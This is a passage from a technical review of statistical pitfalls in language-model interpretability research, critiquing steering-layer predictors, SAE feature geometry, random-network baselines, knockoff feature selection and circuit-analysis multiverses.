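Billa's partial correlation removes only the linear effect of layer depth. Lens accuracy stays at zero for most of the network and then rises sharply, so for arithmetic, a straight line through the layer numbers accounts for only 45% of its variation. If steering also starts to work late, much of the pattern it shares with lens accuracy remains after the control.

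Suppose steering had no effect through layer 20 and the same effect at every later layer, for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. The effect would depend only on depth, yet its partial correlation with Billa's arithmetic accuracies, controlling for layer, would be 0.92, higher than any figure in the table. Such a partial correlation therefore cannot rule out depth as the explanation.

The p-values have a separate problem, because neighbouring layers are not independent observations. Each layer adds a little to the output of the one before, so their results tend to be similar. The correlation between arithmetic accuracy at one layer and at the next is 0.84. A common approximation for the number of independent observations in two such series is:

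n_effective = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

where a and b are the correlations between neighbouring values in each series. If steering effects are as closely related from layer to layer as arithmetic accuracy is, Billa's 130 data points are worth about 22. The p-value for the pooled partial correlation then rises from below 10⁻⁹ to about 0.02. The 26 layers of a single family are worth four or five independent points, too few for any of the five partial correlations to be significant.

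Billa's second control is a permutation test, which shuffles the steering effects among the layers of each family and recalculates the pooled correlation. None of 10,000 shuffles reached 0.777. But shuffling makes a smooth curve jagged, and almost any two curves that rise late will correlate better than a smooth curve and a jagged one. Billa concedes that the test does not preserve the similarity between neighbouring layers, but replies that the partial correlation "addresses the autocorrelation concern directly". It does not, because the arithmetic accuracies of neighbouring layers still have a correlation of 0.84 after a linear adjustment for layer.

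The third control keeps only the combinations of layer and family where lens accuracy is above zero. Billa reports that accuracy still correlates positively with steering success among these, while layer depth alone does not separate effective layers from ineffective ones. This is the most relevant of the three controls because it drops the long stretch of layers where accuracy stays at zero, but Billa gives no correlation coefficient for it.

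A better permutation test would keep every curve intact and swap whole curves between families, for instance pairing the accuracy curve for arithmetic with the steering curve for geography. If the swapped pairs correlated almost as well as the true ones, the correlation would come from the shape that all the families share. The regression could also treat each layer as its own category, as Hase and colleagues did for fact editing. It would then test whether families with higher accuracy at the same layer, such as layer 22, also respond more to steering.

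The simplest way to check whether lens accuracy helps in choosing a layer is to compare it with a fixed rule. Steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy achieved at least 99.6% of the best possible effect in all five families. Always steering at layer 24, the second-last, did equally well in three families but achieved 92% of the best effect in arithmetic and 79% in geography, so the lens helped in two of the five. Billa emphasises the comparison with the middle layer, which is a common choice but a much weaker baseline, because steering there had almost no effect.

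The geography result also depends on Billa's decision to exclude the final layer. If that layer is included, the lens points to layer 25, where steering achieves 0.1% of the best effect. Billa calls the final layer anomalous because lens accuracy collapses there on some other models.

### From mixed to controlled concepts

Billa also asks which concepts can be steered at all. Each concept is one data point, which pairs its highest lens accuracy with its largest steering effect at any layer. Depth is less of a confound here because the comparison is between concepts rather than layers.

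Among the original families, the correlation was only 0.18 (p = 0.54). Billa attributes this to differences in the number of possible answers, the number of prompts used to compute each steering direction, and the format of the prompts. Billa therefore tested 25 new families, each with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia, and about 22 items per answer in consistent templates. With these families, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models.

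There is a good case that this removed a confound, because a direction estimated from three prompts is mostly noise, and a researcher could have known this before seeing any results. Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole change. A ρ of 0.18 with a p-value of 0.54 implies about 14 data points, and with samples of 14 and 24, the gap between 0.18 and 0.86 is about three standard errors.

The paper mentions no plan fixed in advance, and building a new set of concepts involves many choices. One of them, including concepts with very low lens accuracy, may account for much of the improvement. On Gemma-2-2B, the five original families all have a peak lens accuracy of at least 0.28. Half of the 24 usable new families peak below 0.1, and steering barely affects any of those 12. Including them raises the correlation between accuracy and steering effect even if accuracy doesn't predict the effect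 among the other families.

Billa acknowledges this floor effect and recalculates without those concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, ρ falls to 0.52 for the remaining 12 concepts, with a p-value of about 0.08. The values in Billa's list give an R² of 0.61 for all 24 concepts and 0.33 for those 12.

On two larger models, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, the correlations among the concepts above 0.1 are still 0.86 and 0.84. This is the strongest evidence that lens accuracy helps predict which concepts respond to steering. But all five models were tested on essentially the same concepts, so we can't tell from these tests whether the result depends on that list. Repeating the tests on a new list, drawn up before anyone runs the models, would help answer this.

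### How much of the result is built in

Billa explains the link between lens accuracy and steering by the model's last step, which treats the activations and the added direction roughly separately:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

In the last few layers, lens accuracy and steering success come close to measuring the same thing. Lens accuracy is high when the activations already point towards the tokens of their answers. The steering direction is a difference between averages of those same activations, and adding it makes the chosen answer more probable if the direction, once rescaled and unembedded, gives that answer a high score. Little computation remains after these layers that could change the outcome.

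Billa sees this as a strength, because the logit lens "measures exactly what the steering mechanism uses". This overlap makes the correlation easier to believe, and the predictor can still help someone pick a layer even though the correlation is partly built in. But the correlation gives little support to the idea that learning how a model works out an answer helps people change that answer.

In Billa's comparison with the tuned lens, the tuned lens finds the right geography answer at layer 22 for 70% of prompts and the logit lens for only 26%, so the tuned lens is much better at detecting what the activations contain. Yet it is mostly worse at choosing a layer for steering. Steering at the layers it picks achieves 8% of the best effect for analogies, 47% for sequences and 88% for word transforms, and has a slightly negative effect for arithmetic. It picks the best layer only for geography.

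The direction also matters more than depth. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, by taking the unembedding matrix row for a chosen word, scaling it to the length of the last token's activations, and adding it to them. From layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task, this made the word the top prediction for at least 90% of items. Random directions of the same length succeeded on at most 4%.

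Steering can therefore work at early layers if the added direction points at the right output token. This supports Billa's explanation but casts doubt on the further claim that no method can steer a concept at a layer that does not yet represent it. It also shows how much the choice of outcome matters, because any direction that points at a token will do well if success means making that token more probable.

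Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, show how to test whether steering does more than raise the score of a tool's name. They steered models from calling one software tool to calling another, then removed the part of the steering direction that lay along the output directions of the tool names and rescaled the rest to the original length. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs of tools still switched, so steering there amounted to raising the score of a name. At the middle layers where steering had its largest advantage over raising that score, 92% to 100% of the switches remained.

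Repeating this test with Billa's concepts at layers 18 to 24 would show how much of the steering effect remains when steering doesn't directly promote the answer's token. Steering for a broader behaviour would also be a useful test, because Billa's main results all concern single-token answers. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found the strongest effects at or before the middle of the network and almost none near the output in two of their three models. A measure that peaks in the last few layers would probably select poor layers for steering truthfulness.

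### Comparing features within one layer

Researchers can also hold a confound fixed when they collect the data, instead of adjusting for it later. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, which compared how easily interpretability methods find a quirk trained into a model. A model that shows its quirk more often might be easier to interpret for that reason alone, so they adjusted the training until almost all versions of a model showed the quirk at rates within 6 percentage points of a reference version. Large differences in interpretability remained, so differences in how often the models showed the quirk were not the main cause.

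In *Look Before You Steer*, Muhammad Khan and colleagues held depth fixed by comparing SAE features from the same layer. They chose features related to refusal and amplified each one with eight coefficients from 0.25 to 20. For each feature, they recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. They then tried to predict this coefficient from the SAE's weights alone.

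The main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and the 50 most similar directions in the dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Features with higher neighbour density needed smaller steering coefficients, so most of the correlations are negative. This may be because amplifying one feature also amplifies similar ones. In the condition with the strongest correlation, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of other features.

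Some features never reached the threshold. Khan and colleagues call these features censored, because they know only that the required coefficient exceeds 20.

| Model and layer | Relative depth | Censored | ρ, all features | ρ, censored features left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% | −0.206 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger SAE | 77% | 11% | −0.394 | −0.435 |
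| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% | −0.222 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | – | −0.149 | −0.125 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 3% | −0.523 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% | −0.258 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0% | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0% | −0.220 | −0.220 |

Each row covers a single layer, so differences in depth can't explain any of these correlations. In that respect, even a ρ of −0.2 is more informative than Billa's 0.777.

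The column for all features is the fairer guide, because nobody choosing a feature knows in advance whether it will be censored. The two columns differ most at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. Khan and colleagues point out that censoring weakens a rank correlation by creating ties, but ties explain only part of the difference. If the 27 censored features had been as crowded as the others on average, ρ would have weakened from −0.512 to about −0.27, but it weakened to −0.222. The features hardest to steer were therefore no more isolated than the rest, contrary to the hypothesis.

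At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, the censored features do seem to have been more isolated, as the hypothesis predicts. In Qwen3-8B, they were more crowded, and ρ fell from +0.275 with all 113 features to about 0.01 without the 15 censored ones. Khan and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B result as geometry predicting whether a feature can be steered at all, but the relationship is the opposite of the one they hypothesized.

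Comparing correlations between layers makes depth a confound again. Khan and colleagues conclude that the relation weakens in the deepest layers, but the correlations in Gemma-2-2B show no clear trend. For all features, they are −0.206, −0.222 and −0.149 at layers 20, 22 and 24, each with a standard error of about 0.1 given 100 features per layer. The activations at layer 24 were also about 2.5 times as large as at layer 22, so the same coefficients steered much more strongly and left many outputs incoherent.

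Khan and colleagues also suggest that larger models have more orderly geometry, because the correlation at layer 20 is stronger in the 9B model than in the 2B model. But layer 20 is 48% of the way through the larger model and 77% of the way through the smaller one. Model size and relative depth change together, so either could explain the stronger correlation.

The measurement of refusal also adds uncertainty. A program counted an output as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so it missed refusals worded differently. In a check on 160 outputs, 46 of the 47 it counted were real refusals (97.9% precision), but it found only 46 of the 80 real refusals (57.5% recall).

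Khan and colleagues argue that these misses mean the true relation is stronger than the reported one. That would follow if the misses were random, but the program's agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20, so its errors depend on the quantity it helps to measure. The program is also biased towards features that trigger stock phrases. If those features tend to lie in crowded regions, neighbour density may partly predict how the model words a refusal.

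### Ranking features without predicting magnitudes

Steering with a feature requires a coefficient, which a ranking of features does not provide. Khan and colleagues therefore tested whether geometry could predict the logarithm of the required coefficient. They measured accuracy by cross-validated R², fitting a regression on some of the features and testing its predictions on the others. Unlike ordinary R², this can be negative, because predictions for new features can be less accurate than guessing the average for every feature.

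They also calculated an AUROC, which here is the probability that the predictor ranks a feature needing a coefficient of 3 or less as easier than one that needs more.

| Model and layer | Cross-validated R² | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.068 | 0.610 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger SAE | −0.005 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.047 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.025 | 0.822 |
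| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | −0.698 | 0.723 |

All of these figures exclude the censored features. At layer 36 of the larger model, the squared errors were 70% larger than those from always guessing the average.

A predictor can even rank features perfectly and still fail this test, because the test depends on how close the predicted values are as well as their order. Suppose five features have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and need coefficients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. Spearman's ρ is 1, and a straight line fitted to all five points has an R² of 0.64. Cross-validation instead predicts each feature's coefficient from a line fitted to the other four. Without the last feature, the line predicts a coefficient of 5 where the true value is 20. Without the first, the line is so steep that it predicts −6.5 where the true value is 1. The cross-validated R² over all five predictions is about −0.48.

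Two of Billa's concepts are a real example of the same problem. On Gemma-2-2B, parity (even or odd) has a higher peak lens accuracy than phase (solid or liquid), at 0.265 against 0.210. Yet steering raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.006 for parity and by 0.146 for phase. Both lens accuracies are above 0.1, Billa's threshold for likely success.

In some of Khan and colleagues' results, the rank correlation is weak. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with the smaller SAE, ρ is −0.288 without the censored features. Squaring it gives 0.08, close to the cross-validated R² of 0.068, so geometry explains little by either measure.

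At layer 20 of the larger model, a ρ of −0.546 would suggest an R² of about 0.30, but the cross-validated R² is 0.025. Khan and colleagues attribute such gaps to the coarse set of steering coefficients. At layer 20 of the smaller model, for instance, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5.

Coarseness alone is probably not enough. A yes-or-no outcome is coarser still, yet an AUROC of 0.822 corresponds to an R² of about 0.30 if the easy and hard groups are equally large and their scores are normally distributed with the same spread. A few very poor predictions could have lowered the cross-validated figure, although taking logarithms reduces the influence of extreme values. A plot of predicted against actual coefficients would show whether this happened.

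For now, geometry can help someone decide which features to try first, particularly at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but even for that its advantage over a simple test is uncertain. With the larger SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Khan and colleagues also ranked features by how much the refusal rate changed at a coefficient of 1. This ranking gave a ρ of −0.339, compared with −0.435 for neighbour density, a small difference for 89 features. Using geometry avoids that one run per feature, but finding the right coefficient still requires steering the model at several strengths.

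## Random networks, multiple comparisons and false discoveries

Layer depth can make an interpretability finding look more useful than it is. Researchers can also be misled by a method that finds convincing patterns in any network, even one with random weights that has learned nothing. A random network can therefore serve as a null model. If the method gives similar results on it, the finding is weak evidence about what the trained network has learned.

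### From a dead salmon to a random BERT

In 2009 Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes called voxels, and researchers at the time often tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. This standard analysis found voxels in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted emotional situations.

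Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did something similar with BERT, an early language model. They gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then looked at the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative.

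The number of correlations with sentiment that are significant by chance depends on how many layer-component pairs a researcher tests. BERT-base has 12 layers, so testing ten components in each, for example, makes 120 tests. If no component is related to sentiment, about six will still be significant at the 0.05 level. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to reach that level. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, which raises the required correlation to about 0.20 and would usually eliminate all six.

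As in Billa's data, neighbouring layers are not independent, even when the weights are random, so a chance correlation in one layer tends to reappear in the next. The expected number of false positives is still six, but they may come in runs across several layers, which look more like a real pattern than six isolated ones.

### Why a correction is not enough

Correcting for the number of tests is enough in the salmon study because a dead brain contains no information about the photographs, but a random network does contain information about its input. It assigns each token a random list of numbers, and the later layers scramble these lists without necessarily erasing the differences between them. A review that contains "awful" therefore produces different activations from one that contains "superb", and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

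A correlation that arises this way will reappear in new sentences, and a larger sample will make its p-value smaller, so it can remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues also trained a simple probe on the random BERT, and it predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

A claim about what a model has learned should use a random network as its baseline, rather than chance. Suppose a probe is right 70% of the time on a trained network and 65% of the time on a random one, where guessing would give 50%. The probe beats guessing by 20 percentage points, but training the network accounts for only 5 of them.

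### Testing against randomised networks

Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a significance test:

1. Choose a measure of how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data or the share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces.
2. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record the result, T.
3. Make B null networks with the same architecture but random weights.
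4. Apply the same method to each null network and record its result.
5. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as high as T) / (B + 1)

If a probe does better on the trained network than on each of 20 null networks, its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one null network matches the trained network, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095.

The first version of the paper applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 20 null networks each:

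| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a trivial guess | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer better, by a large margin | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Better, most of all in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better, by a much smaller margin |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Better even before the first layer (R² about 0.12) | Final layers significantly better |

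BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and with 20 random networks, one that scores well by chance is enough to prevent significance. For parts of speech, random networks probably do well because most words usually keep the same part of speech from one sentence to the next, so a probe that can identify the word can often predict its part of speech.

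These results also need a correction for the number of layers. With 12 layers, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.0042, which is impossible with fewer than 239 null networks. With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and a layer would be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg only if all 12 layers reached that minimum. The part-of-speech result for the middle layers is therefore not significant under either correction. With 100 null networks, the minimum is 0.0099, and three or more layers that reached it would be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. The geographical result is less fragile, because by the final layers the trained model led the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

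The geographical test also used a different null model. It kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer, and randomised only the layers. What a researcher can conclude depends on this choice:

| Null model | What it removes | What a better result on the real network supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between texts and labels | The activations contain information about the label |
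| All weights random | Everything the network learned | Training made the information easier to read |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | What the layers learned | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| Randomly rotated activations | The role of individual neurons | The finding depends on particular neurons |

A randomly initialized BERT can pass the shuffled-label test, since its activations contain information about the words. An ordinary linear probe learns equally well from rotated activations, so it can't pass the rotation test. Rotation is a sensible null model for claims about single neurons but not for claims about directions.

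Méloux and colleagues call ruling out such artefacts "a very low bar". A probe that does better on the trained network than on a random one is evidence that the network learned something about the label, but the network may not use that information, and changing it may not change the output. They add that tests of usefulness need null models too. A good example is the use of 16 random attention heads in Wang and Veitch's steering experiment to measure what the same intervention achieves without the explanation.

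### Four ways an explanation can fail

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four problems:

- Estimation error occurs when the data are too few or too noisy. For example, the interpretability scores of single SAE features changed a great deal when van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages.
- Misspecification occurs when no explanation of the permitted kind fits. If a network's activations record two yes-or-no facts separately, no linear probe can reliably tell whether exactly one of them is true.
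- Non-identifiability occurs when several incompatible explanations fit equally well. For example, two circuits with no components in common may each reproduce a behaviour perfectly.
- A mismatch between quantity and claim occurs when a researcher measures one thing and asserts another. A probe's accuracy measures whether activations contain some information, but researchers may present it as evidence that the model uses that information.

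Méloux and colleagues think that most false discoveries in interpretability result from non-identifiability, which means that more than one explanation fits the data equally well. These include some discoveries made with causal methods, which change the network instead of only observing it. More data of the same kind would not solve this problem, because it reduces only estimation error.

One source of non-identifiability is overdetermination, where an outcome has several causes, each sufficient to produce it. Suppose a network can complete a sentence correctly using either of two components, A and B. A researcher who disables everything except A finds that the network still succeeds, and concludes that A is the circuit. Another researcher who keeps only B reaches the same conclusion about B. Both circuits are as small as possible and reproduce the behaviour perfectly, so researchers can't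 choose between them on accuracy or simplicity.

The number of such explanations grows quickly. If a behaviour takes three steps and either of two interchangeable components can perform each step, there are 2³, or eight, minimal circuits. A search that stops at the first success will find only one of them. This is one reason a circuit search can give different results under different settings.

In the example with two components, a further experiment shows that A is not solely responsible. Disabling only A doesn't stop the network from completing the sentence, because B is still working, and disabling only B also has no effect. Together, the experiments show that either component is enough. In real networks, researchers may not know which combinations to disable. McGrath and colleagues described a "hydra effect" in 2023, in which disabling a component that seemed important changed little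 because other components compensated.

Overdetermination affects interventions as well as explanations. If strengthening either A or B might produce the behaviour, a successful intervention on A does not show that A is special, and removing the behaviour requires disabling both. This fits the evidence on editing facts, where a new answer could be written into almost any layer but an old one was harder to remove permanently.

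Random networks can also yield causal explanations. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can, in general, find a match even in a random network. These methods look for a part of the activations that plays the role of a variable in the algorithm. They test that part by copying its values from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

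The result depends on how much freedom the search has. The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* applied one such method to a random BERT, and its predictions were right less than half the time, worse than chance, no matter how large a part of the activations the search could use. On a simpler task in the method's original tests, accuracy on a random network reached 0.64, but only when the network had 256 times as many internal dimensions as inputs. Random networks are therefore a useful check on causal methods, and one that some methods pass.

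### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on activations from Pythia language models of many sizes and from the same models randomised in several ways. In many settings, the SAEs from random models had similar interpretability scores and reconstruction quality to those from trained models.

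Random BERT suggests a likely reason. If a random network keeps different words distinct, an SAE can find a feature that responds to a single word, and a language model can easily describe that feature. A high average score shows that the texts that activate a feature have something in common, but not that the feature is part of a computation the network learned. Differences in score between SAEs trained on the same model may still be meaningful, so this result doesn't refute the link between interpretability and steering across the 90 SAEs.

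*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. The paper compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines: one with fixed random directions, one whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, and one with a fixed random encoder.

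They tested each SAE in several ways. The probing test predicts a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from the single most relevant feature. The editing test copies feature values between subjects, for instance from Tokyo to Paris, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others. These are results for one SAE architecture at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

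| SAE | Variance explained in the activations | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs on both. But the probing score comes from the baseline with random directions, which does much worse at editing, while the editing score comes from a different baseline, with directions kept near random ones, which does worse at probing. Choosing the best of several baselines for each measure makes random components look better than any single baseline does.

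The editing score should also be measured from about 0.5, which is what an edit that changes nothing should score, because it fails to change the intended fact but preserves all the others. Relative to 0.5, trained SAEs gain 0.22 and random directions only about 0.05. At layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines 0.491 to 0.509, so none of them did much better than leaving the model alone. Their similar scores are therefore weak evidence that random components edit as well as trained ones.

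Only one baseline matches trained SAEs at editing, and its directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. That limit allows a lot of movement. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and also reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction almost certainly lies outside the permitted regions, but a feature doesn't have to match a direction exactly to be useful for editing. This baseline therefore shows that limited learning can be enough for editing, but it doesn't show that random directions are enough.

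Trained SAEs also did better in the paper's significance tests. Across two architectures and three combinations of model and layer, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The paper reports that roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons showed no significant difference, but the counts give 19 of 60, or about a third. With three runs per SAE, even a moderate difference could fail to reach significance.

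The evidence against the interpretability score is stronger. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The SAE with directions kept near random ones averaged 0.88, and the trained SAE averaged 0.90. With a random encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. These scores come from a single run, but they agree with the results from random language models.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four architectures explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. They argue that features would be even harder to recover from real activations, because real features are correlated. But the artificial data were harder in one way, because about 20 features were active at once in only 100 dimensions.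 The SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B used about 160 features at once in 2,304 dimensions, less than half as many per dimension.

Some of the near-ties could come from insensitive measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the quality measures in SAEBench by repeating them on the same SAE, comparing them with the truth on artificial data, and testing whether they could distinguish SAEs from different stages of training. Two measures failed more than one of these checks, and the others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than of SAEs themselves.

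### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

A random baseline tests a method as a whole. A researcher with a list of promising features also needs to know how many of them are false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each feature with a synthetic copy. The experiment used an SAE trained on layer 3 of the small model Pythia-70M, and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative:

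1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activity, out of 32,768.
2. Generate a synthetic copy of each feature. The copies should have the same correlations with one another, and with the other features, as the originals do, but the procedure never uses the sentiment labels.
3. Fit one regression that predicts the label from all 1,024 originals and copies, with a penalty that pushes unneeded coefficients towards zero.
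4. For each feature, subtract the size of the copy's coefficient from the size of the original's. Call the difference W.
5. Find the smallest threshold t that satisfies the following condition, and select every feature with a W of at least t:

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

If a feature adds nothing to what the other features reveal about the label, its copy should do just as well, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed it. At most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or below, because adding one to the count gives 12/129, or 9.3%, while a twelfth feature would raise it to 13/129, just over the 10% limit.

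The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these particular 129 discoveries could be false, contrary to what the paper suggests. The limit also does not support the paper's conclusion that the other 383 features are noise. If two features respond to the same words, each adds little information beyond the other, and the regression may give neither a large coefficient.

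The guarantee also depends on the copies being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are zero on many inputs and never negative. A copy that is almost never exactly zero is easy to distinguish from its original, so the regression may not be equally likely to select a useless feature and its copy. The experiment used a single random seed, and a new set of copies could change which features are selected.

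Enkhbayar reports an effect size as further evidence that the selected features are real. Their average W is 1.79 standard deviations higher than that of the rejected features (Cohen's d). But the procedure selected these features for their high W, so a large gap was inevitable and adds no evidence beyond the knockoff test itself. If all 512 values were normally distributed noise, the top 129 would exceed the rest by about 2.7 standard deviations on the same formula.

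A knockoff test checks whether a feature helps predict the labels that people gave the reviews. Steering depends on whether Pythia-70M uses that information to choose its next word. Even a perfect knockoff test would not establish this, because the model might represent the information without using it.

Replacing the human labels with the model's own output would not solve this, as Burns, Thomason and Tansey explain in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2020). The inputs fully determine the output, so almost any change to an input alters the output slightly, and nearly every input would count as important. Burns and colleagues instead replace part of the input with plausible but uninformative content and test whether this affects the output more than expected, while limiting the false discovery rate.

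In one example, an image classifier gives a photograph of two impalas a 0.904 probability of showing an impala. Replacing the animal on the right lowers the probability to 0.307, but replacing the one on the left lowers it only to 0.898. Both animals fit the label, but only the one on the right has much influence on the classifier's answer.

A feature that influences the output may still be a poor means of controlling it. Amplifying the feature beyond its normal range may make its effect disappear or the text incoherent, and if it is suppressed, other components may compensate. Similarly, AxBench's linear probes detected concepts well but steered badly. Researchers could test Enkhbayar's selection directly by steering with the 129 chosen features and with 129 rejected ones that are about as active, then comparing how much each group changes the sentiment of new text.

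## One circuit analysis run under thousands of defensible settings

Researchers who analyse the same trained network can also reach different conclusions by choosing different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a standard circuit analysis of one small model under thousands of combinations of settings, and two randomly chosen analyses disagreed about the circuit 73.2% of the time. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones, but analysts who found circuits of the same size would still often disagree about where in the model the behaviour takes place.

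### How researchers find a circuit

The model is GPT-2 Small, and the task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found that GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences, and traced this to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, some turn attention away from it, some copy the remaining name to the output, and two make the right name less likely.

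They built this circuit by hand. Automated methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if each head's three inputs count separately. A common method, edge attribution patching, has four steps:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with three different names, so that no name is clearly right.
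2. For each edge, multiply the difference in activation between the two runs by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that activation. This estimates the edge's effect without a separate run for every edge.
3. Average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest.
4. Replace the activations on all the other edges and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

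Every step of a circuit analysis involves choices. An analyst might replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt, and might measure success by the gap between the scores of the two names or by how close the circuit's output is to the full model's. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They conclude that a circuit's score reflects these choices as well as the circuit.

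### The multiverse design

In psychology, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed in 2011 that researchers who can choose freely among analyses, without disclosing the choice, can make almost anything look statistically significant. In 2016 Steegen and colleagues proposed the multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the defensible options at each step, run every combination and report all the results. With three ways to exclude outliers, two outcome measures and an optional adjustment for age, a study has 12 possible analyses. If 11 of them show an effect, the finding depends little on the analyst's choices, whereas it depends heavily on them if only three do. A multiverse analysis does not show which options are right.

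Mahale applied this design to circuit discovery, fixing the plan before the main run and taking every option from published software. The seven choices give 18,480 combinations. One of the seven methods for scoring edges crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required threshold. The remaining 7,561 produced a circuit.

Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could serve as evidence under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale therefore used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short claim stating which layers dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed).

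### How often the claims disagree

The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, drawn at random, produce different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that produce claim c. Suppose that five of ten analyses point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw two analyses in order. The claims match in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of them, so the flip rate is 62/90, or 69%.

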